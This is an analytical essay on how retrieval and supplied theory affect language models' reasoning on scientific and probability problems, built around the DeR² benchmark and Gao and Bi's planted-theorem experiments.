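The share equals P(retrieved) only if a failed search does no harm and a successful one helps as much as the oracle text. A negative share means the retrieved documents made the model worse. If the right text doesn't help, the denominator is zero or negative and the share can't be interpreted.

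Extra text could help a model just by indicating the subject of the question. *Tessera* (2026) controls for this by also testing an arbitrary passage of similar length from the same web page as the evidence. Adding the arbitrary passage did not change overall accuracy, while accuracy was 16.7 to 50.3 points higher with the evidence than with the arbitrary passage, depending on the dataset.

Experimenters can also supply the system with one correct piece at a time. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) gives its system the correct data sources, plan, intermediate answers or all the evidence. With all the evidence, the system answered 97–99% of the questions correctly, so nearly all its errors arose before the final step. In hard mathematics, by contrast, the best model in *Re²Math* produced a usable theorem for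 only 12.7% of the gaps, even when given the author's source.

The model has to stay the same across all the runs. Liu and colleagues gave the marked documents to GPT-4o, which scored 87.5%, while their six agents averaged 59.5%. That 28-point gap includes the difference between GPT-4o and the agents' own models, so it overstates or understates what any one agent would gain from better retrieval.

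### DeR²

*Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026), from ByteDance Seed and M-A-P, applies oracle conditions to scientific theory in a benchmark called DeR². The questions cover physics, mathematics and information technology, according to the project page, *DeR² Sandbox*.

PhD students at leading Chinese universities wrote the questions, 81 of them in all, each working only in their own field. They built each question in four steps:

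1. The student chose a theoretical paper from 2023 to 2025 and turned its main result into a question with a short, checkable answer.
2. The student wrote out the reasoning and listed every concept, theorem and formula it needs.
3. An offline model, such as DeepSeek-R1-0528, attempted the question. It had to fail three times without the list. With the list, it had to succeed at least once and fail at least once in three attempts.
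4. The student collected documents from the paper's references, with at least one for each listed concept, and added distractors on the same subject that contain none of the concepts. No document could state the answer.

A question comes with 6.5 documents on average. The researchers ran 14 models twice under each of four conditions:

| What the model gets | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| The question alone | 55.9% |
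| The question, the relevant documents and the distractors | 51.2% |
| The question and the relevant documents only | 62.9% |
| The question and the list of needed concepts | 75.4% |

On these averages, listing the concepts raised scores by 75.4 − 55.9 = 19.5 points, which estimates how much the lack of that knowledge had lowered them. Having to extract the concepts from the relevant documents lowered scores by 75.4 − 62.9 = 12.5 points, and adding the distractors lowered them by another 62.9 − 51.2 = 11.7. These two losses total 24.2 points, more than the 19.5-point gain, so models with the full set of documents scored 4.7 points below their starting average of 55.9. By Xia's formula, the relevant documents alone recovered 7.0/19.5 = 36% of the gain from the concept list, and the full set recovered −24%.

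Models differed a great deal in how they handled the full set:

| Model | Question alone | All documents | Relevant documents only | Concepts listed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.8 | 71.1 | 71.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.2 | 53.7 | 68.3 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5 | 66.0 | 64.8 | 78.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 49.3 | 40.0 | 52.0 | 72.4 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score within about three points of each other in every column except the one with all the documents. Both score about 12.5 points lower with the relevant documents than with the list. Adding the distractors lowers GPT-5.2's score by only another 0.3 points, but Gemini 3 Pro's by 14.6. That difference explains why the full set of documents raised GPT-5.2's score from 65.8% to 71.1% and lowered Gemini's from 64.2% to 53.7%.

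All 14 models did better with only the relevant documents than with none, but only GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash did better with all the documents than with none. The other 12 did worse. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* attributes the losses to models dropping a workable line of reasoning when documents appear and then failing to build a new one from them.

Some of the 11.7 points may have a simpler cause. The instructions told the model to list the files, open them one at a time and stop when it had enough. A model could therefore open a plausible distractor and stop too early. The 11.7 points would then partly reflect which files the model opened, much like the unopened pages in Pagadala and colleagues' tests.

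### How many of the needed concepts the models used

The researchers also checked whether the models used the theory they received. For five of the models, another model read the written reasoning, listed the concepts it used and matched them against the student's list:

| What the model gets | Needed concepts used | Average score of the five models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The question alone | 27.9% | 55.2% |
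| All documents | 27.8% | 48.8% |
| Relevant documents only | 28.0% | 61.7% |
| Concepts listed | 68.6% | 75.0% |

The models used about 28% of the needed concepts whether or not they had the documents containing those concepts. If these figures are right, retrieving the correct paper barely helps a model use the paper's theory in its solution, but stating the theory in a few lines helps a great deal.

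The five models scored about 55% with the question alone while using only 28% of the concepts a solution supposedly needs. Either many of the listed concepts weren't necessary, because another route leads to the answer, or the count misses concepts that a model used in its own words. Some list entries run to two or three sentences, so a partial match must be hard to judge. A model given the list can also repeat its wording, which makes a match more likely, so the measured increase from 28% to 69% is probably too large.

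The count didn't change between no documents and relevant documents, which is harder to explain away. A model that learned a theorem from a paper should mention it at least a little more often, whatever the wording. But the relevant documents raised the five models' average by 6.5 points, so they helped in some way that the count doesn't capture.

Even with the list, the models left out almost a third of the concepts. In one case, DeepSeek-V3.1 had to count the equations in a system from algebraic geometry. The list included the theorem for building the system, but the model didn't use it. Instead, it made up a rule and added the number of descents in each of three permutations (a descent is a place where a number is larger than the next one). That gave 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, but the correct answer was 7. Search can't fix this kind of error, since the theorem was already in the input.

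### Weak points of the study

One model, Doubao Seed 1.6, graded the answers, matched the concepts and labelled the causes of errors. Its grading instructions give partial credit and count the quality of the reasoning, including whether it uses all the necessary concepts. This favours the condition with the concepts listed, because a run in that condition could score higher than another run with the same final answer.

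The error labels are even less certain. Doubao classified a sample of up to 50 wrong answers per model and condition. It attributed about 40 per model to a missing core concept when the model had all the documents, and 39 when it had only the question. But the published analysis of DeepSeek's made-up rule also cites a lack of core concepts, even though the list was in the input. "Missing" therefore seems to mean missing from the reasoning, so the label can't distinguish a search failure from a reasoning failure.

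Models are generally poor at this diagnosis. For *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people marked the decisive mistake, its cause and a repair in 1,243 failed search runs. With GPT-5.5, the strongest existing method got all three right in 26.6% of the runs, and the paper's own method did so in 32.3%. The paper's method placed the decisive mistake in roughly the right spot 58.7% of the time. Doubao had an easier task, because the solutions it checked were shorter and it had the correct reasoning to compare them against, but its labels are still not reliable enough to establish small differences.

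The documents may also have lacked the needed passages. Some models couldn't take in the full texts, so the researchers used a program that cuts any text over a limit (30,000 characters by default) to its first and last 15,000 characters. A theory paper of 90,000 characters would lose the middle two-thirds, where the main derivations usually are, and much of what remains at the end may be references. If this happened often, part of the 12.5-point loss comes from missing text rather than poor reading by the models.

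In at least one case, Gemini 3 Pro answered from incomplete text. The task was to find the black hole solution in a theory of gravity with an additional "bumblebee" field. The model opened a paper on a similar black hole, noted that the text it received lacked the derivation, and pieced together a formula from a later equation. Its answer had no term for electric charge.

*Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* faults Gemini for ignoring the "external coupled matter field" in the question. But only the concept list, not the question, identifies this matter as an electromagnetic field. So the list can also clarify an unclear question, much as Majurski and Matuszek's rewritten questions did, and part of the 19.5 points may come from that.

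The screening also distorts the scores. A question was kept only if an older model failed it three times, yet the 14 tested models averaged 55.9% on the question alone, so much of the set was within their trained knowledge. The older model also had to fail at least once when given the concepts. The questions are therefore hard even for someone who knows the theory, and this selection accounts for some of the 24.6 points that the tested models miss when given the concepts. The 14 models also predate the ones that solved 46 or more of the 50 TheoPhysEval problems.

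Finally, the tested models did not have to search. The documents they needed were always among the files they were given (6.5 on average), so P(retrieved) was 1 and the study measures only what happens after retrieval. A working agent would also have losses from bad queries and rankings. But it could look for a clearer explanation in a textbook, while the tested models had only references from one research paper.

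### The same split on general questions

Two studies of factual questions found large losses at different steps. Both used a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters.

*CoSearch* (Zeng, Collins and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent's score drops because useful passages are ranked too low. Each search fetched 50 passages from Wikipedia and showed the agent the top five. In an oracle version, the program moved every fetched passage that contained the known answer to the top. This raised the average score, based on word overlap with the known answer, from 0.546 to 0.626 across seven question sets. For an agent with 3 billion parameters, the score rose from 0.440 to 0.558.

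The oracle only reorders the 50 passages, so it can't help when the query doesn't retrieve the right one. It also isn't an upper limit, because it doesn't promote passages that hold an intermediate fact. On one set, an ordinary ranker the team had trained scored 0.587, slightly above the oracle's 0.584. For the biased coin, this oracle would have nothing to promote, since no general page on patterns contains the answer 8.6. A person who knows the theory has to mark the right passages, as the students did for DeR².

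Lu and colleagues studied what happens after retrieval by putting the right passage in every input and adding more and more distractors. Accuracy fell as the distractors increased. Because the right passage was always there, the fall has to come from how the models used the text.

The remedy is a small trained component that picks the start and end of each useful stretch of text. A program then extracts those stretches word for word, and the model reads only them. The average score on six question sets rose from 19.1% to 33.0% with the answering model unchanged. Two of the six sets were also used for training, but the other four rose by about as much, from 20.7% to 33.6% on average.

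For theories, cutting carries the same risk as condensing, since it can keep a formula and drop its condition.

### A diagnostic procedure

To find the faulty step in a particular system, an experimenter needs questions for which an expert has marked the right page and written down the theory. The same model then answers all of them with the question alone and with its own search. After that, the experimenter changes one thing at a time, keeping the earlier changes in place:

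| Change | If accuracy rises a lot, the fault lies in |
| --- | --- |
| Place the right page at the top of the agent's first search results | Deciding to search, the query, the retriever or the collection |
| Put the page directly into the input, next to the pages the search returned | Choosing which page to open |
| Remove the other pages | Handling distractors |
| Replace the page with a short statement of the theory and its conditions | Getting the theory out of the page, or keeping its conditions in a summary |

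The short statement of the theory is the kind of help Gao and Bi gave in their planted-theorem tests. If accuracy is still low with it, the model can't apply the theory or do the calculation, and better search won't help. If the model does about as well with the question alone as with the statement, it wasn't missing the theory. If it scores lower with its own search than with the question alone, the retrieved pages are making its answers worse.

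A large rise from the first change still leaves several possible causes of the failure. The log shows whether the agent searched at all. If it did, the expert can write a query and send it to the same retriever. If that query returns the page, the agent's wording was at fault. If it doesn't, the experimenter can search the collection for the page by title to see whether the retriever ranked it too low or the collection lacks it.

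A small difference between conditions, such as five points on 100 questions, could easily be due to chance. If a change fixes 25 wrong answers out of 100 and makes 10 correct ones wrong, the 15-point gain has a standard error of about 5.7 points.

In DeR², Gemini 3 Pro gained 14.6 points when the distractors were removed, which suggests that stricter filtering of its search results would help. GPT-5.2 gained almost nothing from removing them but 12.4 points from the short statement, so a better way of condensing pages would probably help it more.

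## What happens when the model is given the right theory

The last change in that procedure replaces the retrieved page with a short statement of the theory. Gao and Bi measured how much such a statement helps by itself. They wrote each theory into the model's input without any search, so the gain is roughly the most that a perfect search could have added on their problems.

### Coin problems with the rule supplied

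The main test used 160 problems like the one about heads, tails, heads (HTH). The task in each was to find the average wait for a pattern, the chance that one pattern appears before another, or the wait until either of two patterns appears. The theory was Conway's overlap rule with the fair-betting argument. Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, tried each problem eight times.

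Extra text can change a model's output whatever it contains, so the researchers kept all inputs at the same length, to within 1%. Each input contained one of these texts:

- the theory, with one worked example
- an unrelated theory about counting colourings
- worked solutions to other problems that use the same method
- neutral padding

With a limit of 12,000 tokens per attempt, the model got 37% right with padding and 83% with the right theory. With either the unrelated theory or the worked solutions, it scored about two points lower than with padding.

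The result for worked solutions is consistent with the physics competition tests, where retrieving past problems did not help GPT-4. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) also found that worked examples don't improve the reasoning of recent strong models, which tend to ignore them. A textbook page that states the rule may therefore be a better search result than a similar problem with its solution.

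The theory helped about as much when the researchers changed the symbols and stories in the problems, so the model wasn't just matching words. But the gain shrank with a longer limit and a stronger model:

| Model and token limit | Right with padding | Right with the theory | Median tokens in correct solutions, padding | Median tokens in correct solutions, theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
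| Qwen3-14B, 12,000 | 37% | 83% | 10,200 | 6,300 |
| Qwen3-14B, 32,000 | 65% | 91% | 12,600 | 6,400 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 64,000 | 88% | 95% | 21,100 | 22,000 |

### Saved reasoning or fewer mistakes

Gao and Bi conclude that a theory is useful to the extent that it saves the model reasoning. At the 12,000-token limit, the model ran out of tokens in 59% of attempts when given padding and 14% when given the theory. In the 64,000-token test, the larger model could usually reach the answer without the theory. The solutions it finished were right 92% of the time with padding and 98–99% with the other texts.

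The middle row of the table fits this account less well. With a limit of 32,000 tokens and padding in the prompt, Qwen3-14B ran out of tokens in only 1% of attempts but got 65% right. About 34% of its attempts therefore ended in a wrong answer, compared with at most 9% when it had the theory. Almost all of the 26-point gain came from fewer wrong answers rather than more finished attempts.

The same figures show that finished solutions are a poor guide to unfinished ones, because the model is wrong more often on problems that take longer. At 12,000 tokens, 41% of the attempts with padding finished, and about nine in ten of those were right. The longer limit let another 58% finish, but only about half of these were right (28 of the 58 percentage points).

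The solver could still be making fewer mistakes because the rule shortens the reasoning. Without the rule, it has to work through a system of equations by hand, and each extra line is another chance to make an error.

### Theories that add little

On problems about counting colourings, Qwen3-14B scored 86–95% without the theory. Even a model with 4 billion parameters gained only about two points when given the theory, which could be chance. These models had evidently learned the theory in training.

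Gao and Bi also tried problems about electrical networks. The solver scored about 12% with the theory and 13% without, because it didn't simplify the networks first. The researchers dropped these problems because they had decided in advance to keep only those where the theory added at least 20 points in a trial run. This rule is sensible for comparing good and bad versions of a theory, but it means that some of the large gains below come from problems selected because a theory helps with them.

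The right theory also can't remove work that the answer itself requires. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gave models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, and they still failed at about the same number of disks as without it. With 15 disks, the models have to list 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 moves. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that the same models did very well, using under 5,000 tokens, when asked for a program that prints the moves.

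### Theorems that no model could have memorised

Conway's rule is in the literature, so a model given the coin problems may partly remember it. To rule this out, Gao and Bi made up three random processes and proved a theorem about each, which they call a planted theorem. When they asked two models what they knew about the processes, none of the answers stated a planted theorem.

Two of the processes, which I'll call bead triples and bead swaps, involve coloured beads on a ring. In bead triples, three neighbouring beads rotate and one changes colour. In bead swaps, two neighbours trade places and one changes colour, at a rate that depends on the beads on either side. Both theorems give the long-run probability of each arrangement of beads.

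The particle process is easier to work through. A box holds an even number of particles of several kinds. At each step two random particles collide, and the pair either vanishes or turns into another pair, at a penalty r that depends on the two kinds. The question is the average total penalty until the box is empty. The theorem says to look for a weight b for each kind such that, for every pair of kinds c and d,

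b_c + b_d − (average total weight of what the pair turns into) = r(c, d)

If such weights exist, the answer is the sum of the weights of all the particles in the box at the start.

Suppose, for example, that every colliding pair vanishes and that the penalties are 1 for two A's, 3 for two B's and 2 for an A with a B. The first two penalties give b_A = ½ and b_B = 1½, which add up to 2, the penalty for a mixed pair. A box with four A's and two B's therefore has a total penalty of 4 × ½ + 2 × 1½ = 5. The total is the same whether the two B's hit each other (3 + 1 + 1) or each hits an A (2 + 2 + 1).

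If the mixed pair instead costs 4, no weights fit, so the theorem doesn't apply. A solver who uses it anyway still gets 5. The true average is 8.2, because four times out of five the B's hit A's and the total is 9. Gao and Bi designed about a fifth of their planted problems as traps like this.

The table gives accuracy on the problems that aren't traps. The general hint was to look for probabilities that multiply or for a quantity that stays constant.

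| Process | Model and token limit | Padding | General hint | Right theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bead triples | Qwen3-14B, 12,000 | 2% | 8% | 78% |
| Bead triples | Qwen3-14B, 32,000 | 16% | 28% | 94% |
| Bead triples | Qwen3.6-27B, 32,000 | 1% | 8% | 48% |
| Bead triples | Qwen3.6-27B, 64,000 | 58% | 65% | 99% |
| Bead swaps | Qwen3-14B, 32,000 | about 0% | 1% | 82% |
| Particles | Qwen3-14B, 32,000 | 37% | 72% | 100% |

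These gains are much larger than the gain on coins at the same limits. The hint alone gave more than half of the full gain on the particle problems, so a search that returned only a page on the general principle could have helped a lot there. The hint did little on the bead problems.

The scores with the right theory are high partly because these problems become easy once the solver has the theorem. Harder problems remain difficult even with such help. Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026), in *Idea First, Code Later*, gave 19 models the expert's solution idea for 83 programming contest problems, and the average score rose only from 23.2% to 37.7%. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, tested six models on 354 mathematics problems chosen because a small model could solve the steps but not the whole. Depending on the model, there were 33–48% of problems where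 it solved every intermediate step separately but failed the full problem even with an outline and all the intermediate answers. That share fell to 24–37% after removing apparent grading errors.

### Recovering a theorem from solved problems

Gao and Bi also tested whether a model could write the planted theories itself. They gave Qwen3-235B 30 solved problems from each process and let it run code on small cases. It then wrote a note of up to two pages for the solver. They did this three times per process and repeated it with the smaller Qwen3-32B. They scored each set of notes with a ratio like Xia's share recovered, but used the notes instead of retrieved documents and padding instead of no documents.

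With the larger model's three notes, Qwen3-14B scored 40%, 43% and 59% on bead triples at the 12,000-token limit. The average is about 47%, so the notes recovered (47 − 2)/(78 − 2), or about 60%, of the gain. They recovered 48% of the gain on particles and almost none on bead swaps. The smaller model's notes recovered 39% on bead triples and none on the other two tasks.

In an early version of the test, models could write a note without running any code, and their notes were guesses. Once the researchers required at least three code runs, the larger model found the planted condition for bead triples in two of three attempts.

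A model could also combine incomplete notes. On the coin problems, the best single note recovered 47% of the gain. A 235-billion-parameter model that merged 12 notes into one recovered 61%, while Qwen3-32B recovered only 31% when it merged the notes. A version that the researchers assembled by hand from the correct parts recovered 84%. This suggests that a strong agent could build a usable theory from several incomplete pages. But the merging model had 40 solved problems to check each rule against, which a search agent usually lacks.

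### When the theory is nearly right

The failed notes are useful here because each resembles something a search could return.

Two of the larger model's three notes on bead swaps are the write-ups mentioned earlier, which had the right form without its condition and left the solver at about zero. In that form, the probability of an arrangement c₁, c₂, …, cₙ is proportional to

M(c₁, c₂) × M(c₂, c₃) × … × M(cₙ, c₁)

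To use this, the solver needs the numbers in the table M. The planted theorem fixes them through a condition that links M to the swap rates f. For a pair x, y with outer neighbours u and v, the product

f(u, x, y, v) × M(u, x) × M(x, y) × M(y, v)

must stay the same as the pair goes through its series of swaps. One of the notes tied M to detailed balance instead. An abstract that announces the form of a result and leaves the equations for page 12 would be just as useless.

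Another note, written by the smaller model, covered only a special case of the particle theorem, the average number of collisions. With this note, the solver got 99% of the questions about collisions right, but 32% of the questions about penalties that depend on the pair, compared with 49% without any theory. In the example above, there are always three collisions among the six particles. Multiplying three by the average of the three penalties gives 6, but the correct answer is 5. The fair-coin rule is likewise a special case of the rule for a biased coin.

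The worst note confidently stated a wrong formula for the particle process. The solver scored 1% with it, compared with 37% with padding. With the same model's other two notes on that process, the solver scored 99% and 100%, so the quality of a source is a poor guide to the quality of a particular page. Formulas may also be especially persuasive. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) reports that models followed wrong hints more readily when the hints were written as equations, and that accuracy fell accordingly.

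Small errors in a note can also lead to wrong answers. In one note on bead triples, one step of the recipe was off by one, and 18 of the solver's answers were exactly the wrong value that this step produces. A retrieved formula can cause the same error if it is indexed from 0 and the problem is indexed from 1.

Even a correct method can lower a model's accuracy. On the coin problems, a note by Qwen3-32B that restated the general method of working through one situation at a time reduced accuracy by 11 points, because it kept the solver from using its own shortcuts. A search about the coin could easily return a page on Markov chains with much the same advice. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar case in which o3-mini dropped a sound approach after receiving a theorem about means that the problem didn't need.

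Finally, a correct theory may not apply to the problem at hand. Given the correct planted theorem, the solver misapplied it on 22% of the bead-swap traps and 47% of the particle traps. Solvers without the theorem almost never gave that wrong answer on the bead-swap traps. Only a fifth of these problems were traps, but a search agent more often finds theorems that don't apply. In *Re²Math*, about seven in eight of the theorems that models found in real sources didn't fit the step.

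Reading the notes carefully did not reliably catch these faults. Two judge models compared 21 notes with the true theorems and agreed on only 10. Testing the notes worked much better. Gao and Bi ranked several candidate notes for the coin problems by trying them on ten solved problems, and this ranking closely matched the one from the final test (rank correlation 0.93).

A solver can similarly test a retrieved formula on a case small enough to work out by hand. For the one-toss pattern "heads", the fair-coin rule gives an average wait of 2 tosses. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the average wait is 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 tosses, so the rule fails for that coin. Passing such a check doesn't prove a formula right. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) found that laws proposed by models could fit the data well without being scientifically valid.

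### Deriving a theory instead of finding it

If a strong model can work out a theory for itself, a failed search only wastes time. Gao and Bi's results partly support this. With padding and 64,000 tokens, Qwen3.6-27B solved 58% of the bead-triple problems, and every solution it finished was right. With half the tokens, it solved only 1%. The rings have between 14 million and 390 million possible arrangements, so the model can't have listed them and must have worked out something like the theorem.

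Stronger models have derived much harder results. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) discusses ten major open problems that OpenAI's AI solved, including the first construction of a non-sofic group. These problems had no published answers to look up. Among the Erdős problems that AI solved with little human help, *From Solvers to Research* lists about 60 with no comparable published work and just under 40 where such work was known beforehand.

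The two dozen problems where people found published work only afterwards are ambiguous evidence, because the model may have seen that work in training. Problem 397, which GPT-5.2 Pro proved, turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). The register also lists only successes, so it can't show how often attempts to derive a solution fail.

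Models may even prefer deriving results from definitions and axioms to citing theorems. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, with every earlier proposition available to cite. About 40% of the models' citations went to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% in the classic human version. Some of that gap exists because Euclid often leaves definitions unstated, but the theorems the models cited were also more distant. An agent with this habit may not search for a theorem that would shorten its work.

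Bead swaps are evidence against relying on models to derive the theory, since Qwen3-14B solved about 0% of those problems without it. Models that guess at these processes tend to assume that the beads are independent, which gives the right kind of answer for bead triples but the wrong one for bead swaps. So the 58% comes from a process where the natural guess helps. Gao and Bi don't report the larger solver's results on bead swaps, and the 235-billion-parameter model failed to find the bead-swap theorem even with code and solved problems.

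The 42% of bead-triple attempts that didn't produce a right answer all ran out of tokens. Gao and Bi suggest that the solver could eventually reason its way to the answer, but the coin results at 12,000 and 32,000 tokens are a reason not to assume so.

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, tested this more directly. They stopped small models partway through wrong solutions and sampled eight continuations from each point. Where all eight failed, prompts such as "Wait, let me double-check" helped only modestly, while a short piece of relevant information from a stronger model helped much more. These points were more common in science than in mathematics. Larger models needed less help but made better use of the information they received. The models tested had at most 14 billion parameters, and some that failed all eight times might have succeeded with more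 attempts.

In formal proofs, *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) found that 45–50% of the retrieved theorems that models used never appeared in their attempts without search. The models might still have proved the same statements without these theorems.

The best test of a current frontier model uses experiments, not proofs. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put 12 models in simulated rooms where one law of physics had been changed, so they could not recall the law or look it up. GPT-6 Astra found and supported the law in 16.7% of runs, and the other 11 models never did. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 didn't help, because the model stopped after about 40 either way. When it failed, it typically established that two red balls attract each other but not how the force depends on distance, which is again the right form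 without its condition. Telling the model that the laws might have changed and giving it a clue raised its success rate to 28.6%.

That setting is very different from a written exam question, and the models had to notice the anomaly for themselves. Models seem much better at derivation on exam-style physics problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 46 of the 50 TheoPhysEval problems without web access, though it may have remembered some of the methods rather than derived them.

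Gao and Bi's evidence covers a few synthetic problem sets, mostly about probability. They tested only open models from one company, all well behind the current frontier. Each planted theory was a clean, short text written for the solver. In DeR², models did much better with a list of the needed concepts than with the papers containing them, so real search would probably help less than Gao and Bi measured. The most useful follow-up would be to give the bead-swap problems to a frontier model with code and a large token limit. The theorem behind these problems is unpublished, and the usual guess about it is wrong, so a high score without the theory would be strong evidence that models can derive a theory they can't look up.
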